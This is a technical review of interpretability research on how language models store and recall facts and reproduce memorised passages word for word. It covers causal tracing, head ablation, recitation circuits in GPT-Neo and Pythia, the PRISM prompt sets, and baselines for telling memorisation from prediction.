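The argument follows almost directly from the definition of pure memorisation, so its relevance depends on how closely real facts fit that definition. The researchers acknowledge that some surnames alone give a clue to the sport. They compare such cases to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. The argument also doesn't rule out some regularity in how the table is laid out across neurons. It applies only to the lookup, and ordinary circuit analysis did work on the stages before and after it, where the model joins the parts of the name and moves the answer.

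In a comment on the first post, LawrenceC pointed to a more extreme case. Models can often regurgitate canary strings, random sequences that people put in documents to reveal later whether a model trained on them. A random string has no macrofeatures. The comment mostly supports the team's pessimism, but it also shows a limit of the athlete task as a model of memory. A model can use Michael Jordan's vector to answer many questions about him, including his sport, team and nationality, whereas a canary string has no subject or attributes, only one arbitrary character after another. A model could recite such strings using equally arbitrary tables, but without any of the surrounding machinery it uses to recall facts about athletes.

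The lookup was still unexplained two years later. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They constructed MLPs that hold chosen facts instead of analyzing trained ones.

### Do all models recall facts this way?

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 correctly completed facts. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token did the most to recover the answer. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention also had a large effect. DeepSeek models built on Llama behaved like Llama, which suggests that the pattern comes from the base model.

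Their other tests gave conflicting results about how much the Qwen models depend on attention. In one, they restored the subject's state but kept the output of a single important layer corrupted. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this removed 84% of the benefit of restoring the state when the layer was an MLP layer, but only 8% when it was an attention layer. But zeroing the outputs of five consecutive early attention layers sharply reduced the number of subject-related words the model could produce. Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing test more, because information can bypass a single blocked attention layer. There were also exceptions within model families. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test, and one DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

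They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. The Pythia circuit suggests another explanation. In that circuit, early attention has to move information about "Michael" to the "Jordan" token before the MLP layers can look anything up, so disabling early attention would severely impair recall even if it stored no facts. Either way, the important activity occurs in early layers at the subject's last token, though the component responsible varies between model families.

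Individual heads also change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B and the finished model, using 160 facts in ten relations. For each predicted token, they traced the components whose contribution exceeded a set threshold. The number of contributing heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. At the first snapshot, 94 of the 113 were general heads, active across whole sentences. By the end, 78 heads contributed only to the answers for particular relations, and 99 contributed only to individual facts.

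The model learned facts about places sooner than facts about people's names, reaching 80% accuracy after about 104 billion tokens of training for places and about 293 billion for names. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which makes the right name harder to single out.

The attention heads tied to individual facts changed most. Only a fifth of the heads identified in either the last intermediate snapshot or the finished model were identified in both. But those two points are nearly 1.9 trillion training tokens apart, so the small overlap doesn't imply rapid turnover. The MLP layers looked much steadier, but *Time Course MechInterp* treats each layer as a single unit and uses a higher threshold for it, and both choices could hide changes among its neurons.

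### Recall as one feature activating others

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, offers a philosophical account of the retrieval step. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream that represents some property, such as "plays basketball". Networks multiply vectors of features by matrices of weights, and there are two ways to read that multiplication:

combination: yₖ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ, so many inputs together determine one output feature k

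recall: y = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ, so each input feature xᵢ scales a stored row of outputs wᵢ

"Michael" and "Jordan" can together activate a "Michael Jordan" feature, which then activates "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". The first step is naturally described as combination, but the second is better described as recall because its content comes from the model's weights.

The obvious difficulty, which Beckmann raises himself, is that both formulas give the same result, so the distinction may lie only in how people choose to describe the network. He proposes a possible test, the connectivity ratio:

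CRₖ = maxᵢ |wᵢₖ| / Σᵢ |wᵢₖ|

If one input has weight 9 and two others have 0.5 each, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests recall. Ten equal weights give a ratio of 0.1, which suggests combination. It is not known whether trained networks divide cleanly by this measure. The Pythia results give some reason to doubt it, because the sport became readable gradually over several layers, with no clear break between identifying the athlete and retrieving the fact.

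Beckmann's account also covers more than factual recall. He suggests that a model can chain such retrievals to turn a short prompt into a long biography. In principle, a feature for a famous speech could also activate the next word of that speech. Recitation might therefore use feature recall too, even if it takes a different path through the layers.

### What to look for in recitation

Three features of the factual route give researchers something to test in recited passages.

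- **A named subject.** A fact prompt depends heavily on one name, and blocking access to it does more damage than blocking the other words. A passage without a name would need some other phrase to play that part. If its next word instead depends a little on many positions, or mostly on the few words just before it, the pattern is different.
- **Early enrichment.** The subject's last token acquires related information in early layers, largely without help from the wider context. The equivalent in a passage would be an earlier phrase whose vector already contains words from the continuation, and which loses them when researchers cancel early MLP updates there.
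- **Later extraction.** Upper-layer attention usually brings the answer to the last position. In recitation, the same heads might fetch the next word from an enriched phrase, or the MLP layers at the last position might produce it directly.

Extraction is a better test of whether recitation and factual recall share a route than early MLP activity or the presence of a name. Early MLP layers process nearby words in any text, and the model may enrich a name whether or not the next word depends on it. If researchers matched the prompts and found that attention supplies most factual answers while MLP layers supply most recited words, that would suggest different routes, even in passages full of names.

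## How does a model reproduce a passage word for word?

A factual prompt usually calls for one word, but to recite the Gettysburg Address, a model has to predict dozens of words correctly in a row. The prompt has to trigger the start of the passage, and each new token has to continue it. Each correct token makes the next one easier to predict, because more of the text so far matches the original. After a wrong token, the model has to continue from text that differs from the original.

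When a model recites a passage, it usually scores the correct next token far above any other. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, measured the gap between the scores of the two top-ranked tokens. In Pythia-2.8B, the gap averaged 8.79 on passages the model recites and 2.01 on other training text. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the top token is about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up at a gap of 8.79 and about 7.5 times as probable at a gap of 2.01. The two sets of texts weren't equally predictable to begin with, so stock wording that any good model could easily predict may explain part of the difference.

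A passage can also have weak points that the average doesn't show, and one near-tie between possible next tokens is enough to end a recitation. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tested sequences from a published list of those that Pythia models had memorised. Of these, 10 to 20% failed the extraction test, though only a small fraction of the tokens came out differently. The likely cause was tiny numerical differences between computer set-ups.

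### What sets a passage off

An early detailed study of triggers, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-Neo 125M, a model small enough to examine component by component. The researchers searched 13,450 passages from the Pile, the public text collection on which the model was trained. For 442 of them, the first 50 tokens were enough to make the model produce the next 50 exactly. Their examples are mostly web boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up forms, trademark notices and navigation code.

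Stoehr and colleagues then replaced the tokens of each prefix with random ones, one at a time. In one sign-up notice, changing the word "email" cut the exact match from 50 tokens to 5, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. The new output was still mostly grammatical, so the model had produced a different plausible text. But few passages depend so heavily on one word. On average, tokens near the end of the prefix mattered most, and the model's output changed less on recited passages than on other training text.

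To find the components involved, Stoehr and colleagues computed gradients, which measure how steeply the model's error on a passage would change if a weight changed slightly. A larger share of the gradient was in the lower layers for recited passages than for other text, in both attention and MLP components. Head 2 in layer 1 stood out. When the model produced the first token of a continuation, this head attended mostly to the rare words in the prefix, and the correlation between its attention and how common the tokens were was −0.97. They suggested that the model may identify a passage by its "bag of its rare words" and use them to look up the rest.

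That suggestion remains a hypothesis. A large gradient shows where a small change to the weights would affect a passage, but the passage may be stored elsewhere. When the same researchers tried activation patching, it pointed to other components.

Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled test of what triggers a model to reproduce a passage. They took a saved checkpoint of a Pythia model and continued training two copies on almost identical data. One copy, the treatment model, also saw new 256-token passages from web pages published after the Pile's cutoff date. The other copy, the control model, shows what the network would have done without them. After a single exposure, even the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 tokens, and only when the passage made up a larger share of a training batch than it would have in Pythia's original training.

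Huang and colleagues also trained models on passages with the tokens shuffled. Shuffling keeps every rare word but destroys the grammar, and in nearly every comparison the models memorised shorter stretches of the shuffled text. They take this as evidence against simple lookup by unique identifiers. This evidence is only indirect, because shuffled text is also harder to store when almost none of its tokens can be predicted from the ones before.

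In a more direct test, they interrupted a recitation. At each step, they replaced the vector at one prefix token, in one layer, with a vector from unrelated text, and checked whether the next token changed. The first tokens of a recitation usually depended on the prefix, but later tokens did so less often. Other tokens depended on more local cues, such as an opening bracket for a closing one, or a verb for its object. Where the prefix did matter, the dependence often persisted into the middle layers, where a vector encodes much more than the identity of its token. No single vector in the prefix determined the whole passage.

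Triggers therefore seem to consist of fairly abstract information spread over several positions, which would explain why similar wording can set off the same passage. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues took versions of GPT-Neo 125M whose weights researchers had edited to suppress particular passages, and varied the prompts by swapping a word for a similar one or by moving the point where the prompt starts or stops. The best variant typically drew out 10 to 15 more tokens of the suppressed passage than the original prompt did. With about 1,000 variants per passage, some improvement is likely by chance. Replacing one word also changes a prompt far less than a full paraphrase does, so the result shows only some tolerance for rewording. A model can recall the capital of France from much more varied prompts.

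### What ordinary language modelling supplies

A reader can predict much of any passage without having seen it. After "of the people, by the", many readers could supply "people" from the pattern alone. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 tokens from 120 recited sequences and found that a control model, which had never seen the passages, also predicted about a quarter of those tokens correctly.

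The remaining three quarters required something learned from the passage, but even for these the two models shared much of the computation. Huang and colleagues ran both models on the same prefix and copied internal states from the treatment model into the control. Copying from a single layer could make the control produce the next one or two memorised tokens, but almost never the next four.

They then tested whether the treatment model's layers had learned anything specific to the passages. For an MLP layer, they gave the control model the input that the layer receives in the treatment model and processed it with the control's weights. If the control still produced the memorised token, its own weights were sufficient for that layer. In most layers, more than half of the effect remained. Only around 30% remained in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, which suggests that these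 low layers contain more of what is specific to the passages. This agrees with the gradients in GPT-Neo.

These results support the view that a model partly rebuilds a passage with its general knowledge of language. However, the interruption test may overstate how much the model rebuilds. The test disturbs one position at a time, so a token could seem independent of the prefix when two positions supply the same information. A token may also depend on memorised words that the model has just produced. Once a model has recited "Four score and seven years ago our fathers", those words are a good prompt for the rest, and the words that started the recitation may no longer be necessary.

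### MLP layers or attention heads?

Researchers have reached conflicting answers about where models store passages. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work as divided between MLP layers and attention heads. The MLP answer came from the search for individual neurons by Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, and the attention answer came from a head that Stoehr and colleagues found.

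Chang and colleagues built two benchmarks, mainly to test the search methods themselves. In the first, INJ, they wrote new information into a small, known set of weights and checked whether a method could find it. The second, DEL, uses passages that a model memorised in its original training, so nobody knows in advance which neurons a method should find. They switched off the neurons that a method had picked and measured how much of the passage disappeared. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find relevant neurons, but removing them often damaged other memorised sequences too. Neurons that contribute to one passage evidently contribute to others, so a successful deletion doesn't show that the deleted neurons stored only that passage.

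The findings conflict partly because researchers examined different parts of the model. A search among neurons can only find parts of MLP layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) classifies recited passages by their attention patterns and excludes MLP layers, because attention links a prefix to its continuation.

Where a model stores a passage is also a separate question from how it recites the passage. When Huang and colleagues froze the attention heads, so that a model could rely only on attention patterns from its earlier training, it still memorised new passages, so memorising new text doesn't require new attention patterns. But the model still needs attention to bring information from the prefix to the current position, so disabling a head could stop a recitation even if the passage were stored entirely in the MLP weights.

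Evidence from training points to low layers for both kinds of component. Eichin and colleagues used checkpoints from across the training of Pythia models to calculate, layer by layer, how a training step on a passage would change the model's error on it. Lower layers were the most involved in both memorising and forgetting. Eichin and colleagues reserve the word "recitation" for passages that appear more than five times in the training data. Updates from the rest of the data tended to push the weights in a direction that undid the memorisation of these passages, which may be why the model needed to see them repeatedly. This effect was small for rarer memorised passages. These findings rest on simulated training steps and only 32 sequences of each type.

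### Circuits that start a passage and circuits that continue it

Lasy and colleagues tried to distinguish how GPT-Neo 125M starts reciting a passage from how it continues. They began with about 16 million Wikipedia extracts, of which the model reproduced 4,047 perfectly. They shortened each prefix until the output no longer matched the original text. To study continuation, they then added either the original next word or the one the model predicted instead.

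To study how recitation starts, Lasy and colleagues needed a different contrast. One shortened prefix describes Kim Woon-sung as "a South Korean fencer". The original text has a full stop next, but the model predicts "who". They paired this prefix with a similar sentence about a South Korean sprinter, which the model doesn't recite but does predict will end with a full stop. They then copied internal values from the sprinter prompt into the fencer prompt. The connections that moved the prediction from "who" to the full stop, and so back to the memorised text, formed the starting circuit.

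This circuit had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the network. The smallest circuit for continuing a passage had just 14. Lasy and colleagues then tried each circuit on the other task:

- Corrupting the starting circuit during a recitation cut the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to about 13%, as much as corrupting the whole network did.
- The 14-connection continuing circuit had only 41% of the full effect on the decision to start.

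They conclude that the components that start a recitation can also maintain it, while others can only maintain it. Size may explain some of this asymmetry, because a larger continuing circuit, also with 141 connections, reached 73%.

Corrupting the circuits had a larger effect on recitation than restoring them. On code from GitHub, corrupting the 14-connection circuit reduced accuracy on memorised tokens from 77.6% to 10.2%. When Lasy and colleagues instead corrupted the network and restored only this circuit, accuracy rose from 9.9% to just 12.8%. They suggest that boosting some alternative word may be enough to block a recitation, whereas starting one may involve different mechanisms for different kinds of text.

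The starting contrast has another problem. A full stop after "fencer" is an ordinary way to end a sentence, and the model also produces one after the sprinter prompt, where it isn't reciting anything. The 141 connections may therefore favour short sentences in general and just happen to return the model to the memorised text. The test also checks only one token, not whether the rest of the passage follows.

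Lasy and colleagues list several limits of their study. They studied a single small model, and all their text came from the Pile. They were sceptical of a 14-connection circuit, which may be a critical piece of a larger mechanism. The starting circuit also performed poorly when they replaced activations with zeros or averages, so it depends heavily on the prompts they constructed. They propose that the model combines a compact, easily disrupted trigger with storage that is spread through the model and hard to change. This would explain why they found recitation easy to break when Stoehr and colleagues had found it robust, but nobody has yet tested the two parts together.

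### Disabling attention

If attention carries the trigger, it should be possible to stop a recitation by disabling attention in the right layers. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, did this in six GPT-Neo and Pythia models of 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. They made every position in a chosen layer attend only to itself:

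normal attention: softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

disabled attention: I · V

The softmax term holds the attention weights, and V holds the information they weight. Replacing the weights with the identity matrix I stops each token from receiving information from other tokens. Menta and colleagues chose this over setting the output to zero, which makes a model produce gibberish.

Menta and colleagues disabled attention in one layer at a time. Doing this in the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's 24 layers greatly reduced recitation but barely affected scores on standard benchmarks. Doing it in the early layers almost eliminated recitation, but it also reduced benchmark scores to chance and made the text incoherent. They conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorisation, while early attention supports general ability.

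The experiment supports a weaker claim, that recitation depends on attention in the late layers more than benchmark performance does. Early layers may be just as important to recitation, but disabling them breaks the model, so the test can't show whether they play a special role. Slight general damage could also lower exact matches more than benchmark scores, since most of the benchmarks are multiple choice. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens, which is more lenient, but a recitation that goes wrong at the fifth token will usually miss most of the later ones too. Larger models lost less of their recitation, so the result may not hold for the much bigger models of late 2026.

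Menta and colleagues also argue mathematically that a change in an early layer can grow as it passes through later ones. Their theorems give upper limits on the size of the change. A higher limit for early layers means that changes there could have a larger effect, but it doesn't prove that they do.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed individual heads instead. They first trained an on-off switch for every head in GPT-2 XL to find those they could remove without worsening the model's predictions on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With prompts and continuations of 32 tokens, removing 729 of the 1,200 heads reduced the number of sequences the model recited from 5,540 to 473. Its predictions on WikiText improved slightly.

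When they chose the heads using LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, they got a different set of 558. Removing those cut the number of recited sequences to 1,133. Since different selections all suppressed recitation, they infer that it is spread across attention. Removing 729 heads at random, as a control, cut the number further, to 330, but ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The number of recited sequences therefore means little by itself, because a badly damaged model also recites less.

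The wide score margins shrank as well. In GPT-2 XL, the average gap fell from 7.68 to 3.86 on recited text, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on other text. Before the removals, heads had also been more likely to put nearly all their attention on one position when the text was memorised, and different heads had more often focused on the same position. Perhaps the model keeps reciting a passage because many heads attend to the same position. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that these measurements are only correlations, and that they did not look at the MLP layers.

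### Six families of models

Most of this work concerns GPT-Neo and Pythia, because researchers need a model's training data to identify text it may have memorised. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, extended it to six model families with known training data, with models of up to 32 billion parameters: Pythia, OpenLLaMA, the code model StarCoder, and three generations of OLMo. They prompted each model with 32 tokens of training text and counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly.

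Within each family, the rate of recitation rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size. Rates differed between families by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder recited nearly 10% of its samples, while the first OLMo models recited the least. Code and other strictly structured text made up 75% of what Pythia 1B recited, but only 40% of what OLMo2 32B did. A result from Pythia may therefore reflect how models recite code as much as how they recite prose.

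In the first of three tests of a model's internal workings, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer, at strengths from 10% to 50% of its typical size, and compared the attention heads' behaviour with a clean run. The noise disrupted early layers. Later layers recovered much of their normal behaviour, but they recovered less on memorised sequences. Chen and colleagues interpret this weaker recovery as a sign that recitation relies on specific, sensitive pathways.

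This seems to contradict the finding that recited passages in GPT-Neo resist changes to the prompt, but the experiments measured different things. Stoehr and colleagues changed one token and looked at the output, whereas Chen and colleagues disturbed every position and looked at internal similarity. A wide score margin could keep the output correct even when the internal states differ somewhat from normal.

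Next, they used the logit lens to read the middle layers. The probability of the final token rose slowly at first and then sharply in the later layers, for both memorised and other sequences. Memorised tokens reached higher probabilities, often above 0.5 well before the final layer. The late jump is therefore a general feature of how these models produce words, so we can learn little about memory from finding it in a recitation.

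In the third test, head ablation, Chen and colleagues replaced one head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer, generated the sequence again and measured how far it diverged. For each example, they listed the 20% of heads that mattered most. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on either. Two random lists would overlap by about 11%. In OLMo3 32B, lists for examples from the same domain, such as code or legal documents, overlapped by 97%, while lists from different domains overlapped by 22%. About 1.4% of the heads in OLMo3 32B were important in every domain, compared with none in Pythia 12B.

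The high overlap within a domain suggests that many passages share a mechanism. Chen and colleagues ran the ablations only on memorised sequences, so this mechanism may not be specific to memory. Heads that matter for all recited code might also matter for code the model hasn't memorised. Running an ablation on equally predictable text that the model hadn't memorised would help to show whether the mechanism is specific to memorised text.

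The location of the important heads also varied between model families. Both Pythia 12B and OLMo2 13B had most of their widely shared heads in the early-middle layers. Beyond that point, their number declined steadily in Pythia, but OLMo2 had more of them in the middle and later layers. Pythia models of different sizes had very similar distributions, with a similarity close to 0.9, while StarCoder differed most from the rest. Chen and colleagues conclude that memorisation has no universal layout and that each family's training recipe shapes its own.

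They propose that early layers identify the passage and gather the information needed to recite it, while later layers turn this into a confident prediction. This would reconcile the early-layer evidence from gradients and training with Menta and colleagues' late-layer results, since damage at either stage would stop a recitation. The ablations don't establish this account, because they show which heads matter but not what each one contributes.

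### Stored information and readout

A model that fails to recite a text may still have it in its weights. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to separate what a model's internal states contain from what reaches its output. They studied membership signals, which are traces that show a text was in a model's training data. A text can leave these traces even if the model would never recite it in full.

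At each layer *l*, Dai and colleagues calculated two quantities:

decodable information D(*l*) = baseline error − error of a trained probe

used information U(*l*) = baseline error − error of the logit lens

The baseline predicts the next token from overall token frequencies alone. The probe is a linear classifier trained on the layer's vectors, so D estimates how much information about the next token the vectors contain. U measures how much of that information the model's own final matrix can already decode. If D is larger than U, the layer holds information that the final matrix cannot yet decode.

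They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, on some maths problems and held back others. Ordinary fine-tuning on the solution text increased both D and U more for the problems the model had seen, and the differences grew with repeated exposure. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reconstructing the solutions instead made readout worse overall, though less so on the training problems, and D showed no comparable difference. They patched states between the models from before and after this reinforcement learning, and traced the effect on one set of problems to somewhere between layers 8 and 20.

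Further training can thus change how visible a text is in a model's output without much change in how much of it the internal states contain. The experiment measured average predictions on maths solutions, so it doesn't show that whole passages can remain in the internal states without appearing in the output. But it is a reason to interpret ablations carefully, because a head whose removal stops a recitation may only have helped to output the passage, not to store it.

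In the subject-based route, early layers gather information about a name at its last token, and attention in later layers usually moves one attribute from there to the end of the prompt. When a model recites a passage, it uses cues at several positions, including words it has just produced, and must find each token in turn. Both processes depend on early layers and attention, but experiments on recited passages have not yet identified a position that plays the same role as the subject's last token.

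## Does a correct completion show that anything was remembered?

Researchers usually choose test prompts that the model completes correctly. Studies of factual recall keep the facts it gets right, and studies of recitation keep the passages it reproduces word for word. But a model can produce the right words without having stored the fact or passage. If a sample contains many such cases, researchers looking for memory inside the model will partly be describing how it guesses.

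*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may have stored nothing about her and given the country where names like hers are common. The answer is correct in both cases, so measuring accuracy can't distinguish them. Saynova and colleagues therefore developed PRISM (Precise Identification of Scenarios for Model behavior), a method for building sets of prompts that each elicit one kind of prediction.

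### Four kinds of prediction

The recipe applies three tests to a prompt and the model's prediction:

1. Is the model completing a fact? The prompt has to supply a subject and a relation, and the prediction has to be of the right type, such as a place name for a birthplace. Predictions like "the" and "a" fail.
2. Is the prediction confident? The same answer has to be among the model's three most probable next tokens for at least five wordings of the prompt, such as "was born in" and "is originally from".
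3. Does the prediction rest on the particular fact, and not on a surface cue?

A prompt counts as generic text if the model isn't completing a fact, and as guesswork if an answer of the right type appears for only one wording. A stable answer counts as a heuristic if a surface cue could explain it, and as exact recall if it is correct and there is no such cue. Answers that appear for two to four wordings are left out because the aim was to collect clear examples of each kind, not to classify every prompt.

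Saynova and colleagues used three filters to detect cues. For name bias, they gave the model a prompt of the form "[Name] is a common name in the following country:" and checked whether its original answer was among the top ten tokens. A prompt's wording can also suggest an answer regardless of the subject, so for prompt bias they replaced the subject with a word such as "He", "She" or "It" and made the same check. Finally, they checked whether the answer appeared inside the subject's name, as when GPT-2 XL completes "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell".

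These filters show that a cue was available, not that the model used it. Lindgren's name sounds Swedish whether or not the model has stored her birthplace. Saynova and colleagues therefore also estimated whether the model was likely to know the fact, using 2019 views of the subject's Wikipedia page, since earlier research had found that models know more about popular subjects. They set the dividing line at a popularity score of 1,000.

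| Set | Source of the prompts | Condition for keeping a prompt | Example and GPT-2 XL's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that start with the article's subject, cut to at most ten words | The original next word doesn't start with a capital letter or a number | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the": "book" |
| Guesswork | Real subjects with few page views | The answer has the right type but appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": "Russia" (correct: Berlin) |
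| Heuristics | Invented names | The answer appears for at least five wordings, and exactly one kind of cue could explain it | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": "Ukraine" |
| Exact recall | Real subjects with many page views | The answer is correct, appears for at least five wordings, and no filter finds a cue | "Palermo is the capital of": "Sicily" |

The researchers took the invented names from an online name generator and removed any that matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A model can't have learned the citizenship of someone who doesn't exist, so if it keeps answering "Ukraine" for Serok Nuvrome, the answer must come from something other than a stored fact.

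Each model needs its own sets of prompts because models differ in what they know and in their biases. Saynova and colleagues built sets for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, all old models by late 2026. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL has 1,322 prompts but covers only 191 different facts. The sets also cover just seven relations, and the subject nearly always comes first in the prompt.

### What was in the standard test set?

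Much of the earlier evidence about factual recall comes from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues created alongside their causal tracing experiments. GPT-2 XL completes 1,209 of the prompts correctly, and Geva and colleagues used these to trace how information moves through the model. Saynova and colleagues ran their own checks on the same prompts.

They found that 510 probably relied on heuristics: 335 had a cue in the wording, 155 had one in the name, and 20 had both. A model needs little knowledge to complete "MacApp, a product created by" with "Apple", or "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of" with "Italy". Judging by page views, 365 prompts had subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to know them. Since 172 prompts had both problems, 703 were doubtful for at least one reason. Another 28 had no page-view score, which leaves about 478 prompts, or 40% of the set,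 that may involve exact recall.

The name filter flagged most of the 205 prompts it could check, but the model may well have remembered some of those facts, so the figure of 510 is not a count of guesses. The 478 may still include guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording per fact and can't be used to test whether an answer is stable.

Some of the prompts were flawed. Eight contained "not", so GPT-2 XL got credit for completing "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of" with "medicine". For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the "recalled" answer more probable. Several of these contained "is affiliated with the religion of", which GPT-2 XL always completed with "Islam".

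### What guesses look like inside GPT-2 XL

Saynova and colleagues then repeated the two main experiments on factual recall, causal tracing and attention knockout, separately for each set. They traced 1,000 prompts of each kind and expressed every result as a share of the probability that the noise had removed:

normalised effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / |P(clean) − P(corrupted)|

Without this step, prompts with very probable answers would dominate the average. The results for GPT-2 XL differed sharply between the sets:

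| Set | Where restoring a clean state helped most | Fall in the answer's probability when the last position couldn't attend to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Middle MLP layers at the subject's last token | About 80% |
| Heuristics | No single place | None |
| Guesswork | Late layers at the prompt's last token | About 40% |
| Generic text | Late layers at the prompt's last token | About 7% |

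The peak in the middle MLP layers, which Meng and colleagues took as the sign that a model was looking up a fact, appeared only for exact recall. It became clearer once Saynova and colleagues removed the doubtful prompts, which supports Meng and colleagues' account of recall. The late peak at the end of the prompt was much smaller for exact recall than for guesses or generic text, so it may indicate that the model is not recalling a specific fact. The two Llama 2 models gave broadly the same results.

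Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristic ones and 330 guesses. The average over this mix reproduced the older result, including the middle-layer peak, although two thirds of the prompts came from sets that didn't show it on their own. They note that this doesn't prove the earlier samples were mixtures. Still, researchers can't infer from such an average how the model handled each prompt.

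The 80% fall for exact recall is larger than the 60% that Geva and colleagues reported, as one would expect if their sample included some guesses. For heuristics, blocking the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers that followed from a name, but clearly raised it for answers that followed from the wording. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada" because of the phrase, and the strange name only makes that answer less likely.

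The logit lens showed another difference. For heuristics and generic text, the answer often came from MLP layers at the last position, with little sign of a lookup at the subject. This complicates the search for a separate recitation route. Even if researchers found that these layers supply the words of a recited passage, they would still have to show that the words weren't just easy to predict, because GPT-2 XL also relies on these layers for ordinary text.

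The differences are large enough for a small neural network to tell which set a prompt came from using causal tracing results alone. It was right for 72% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, 78% in Llama 2 7B and 74% in Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% by chance. Guesses were the hardest set to identify in GPT-2 XL, with 138 correct out of 250. But the network may have been detecting other differences between the sets instead of memory. Half-finished Wikipedia sentences don't look much like fact prompts, and the heuristic prompts are full of made-up names.

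Saynova and colleagues acknowledge that their filters miss some cues. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented names for which no filter found a cue. For example, it linked "Nina Schopenhauer" to philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. More than half of these answers concerned capital cities, which the name filter doesn't cover. The exact-recall set may have the same weakness. It includes "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", with the answer "Japan", but this music genre is named after a district of Tokyo. The page-view threshold makes it more likely that the model had learned the fact, but the name alone could still have been enough to produce the answer.

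Some of the contrast between recall and guesswork may also come from the model's confidence. Saynova and colleagues' main results use high-probability predictions. When they looked at low-probability predictions from the same sets, the last token mattered more.

### How much of a passage could a model produce anyway?

Researchers can use invented names as a baseline for facts, and text that the model can't have seen as a baseline for passages. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data of OLMo 2 32B and another 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

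When prompted for only ten more tokens, the model exactly reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but also 1.84% of the unseen ones. Testing only training text would have made the whole 7.54% look memorised. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the "unseen" passages turned out to be from text in the training data. An exact match on a longer continuation is therefore much better evidence of memory, though such matches are rarer.

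Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a test for a single passage. They calculate the probability that the model assigns to the true continuation, then compare it with the probabilities for N unseen passages:

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high, p is 1/1,000. A low p-value means predictability is unlikely to explain the score, provided the unseen passages are a fair match in source, style and length. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, 2.64% of the 50-token continuations showed memorisation beyond the baseline, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token ones.

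Such a test can also detect memorised text that the model would almost never produce. For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues used a later novel by the same author as the baseline. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book. Only 12.3% of the book was probable enough that someone would almost certainly generate it word for word within 100,000 attempts.

The choice of prompt can also create false evidence. One published method searches for a prompt that makes the model output a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. The method finds such a prompt for Llama 2 13B and the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues reproduced this result, but they also got the model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026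 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. Llama 2 may well have memorised Gretzky's line, but this method can't show that it did.

Some researchers have questioned whether verbatim completion is evidence of training on a text at all. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested whether models could still complete passages after researchers had filtered them out of the training data. Models could still complete about 40% of the passages when the filters removed exact matches, but only about 1% when the filters also removed approximate ones. The drop suggests that the models had learned most of that 40% from near-copies. Cooper and colleagues similarly object that a text isn't really unseen if the training data contains near-copies of it.

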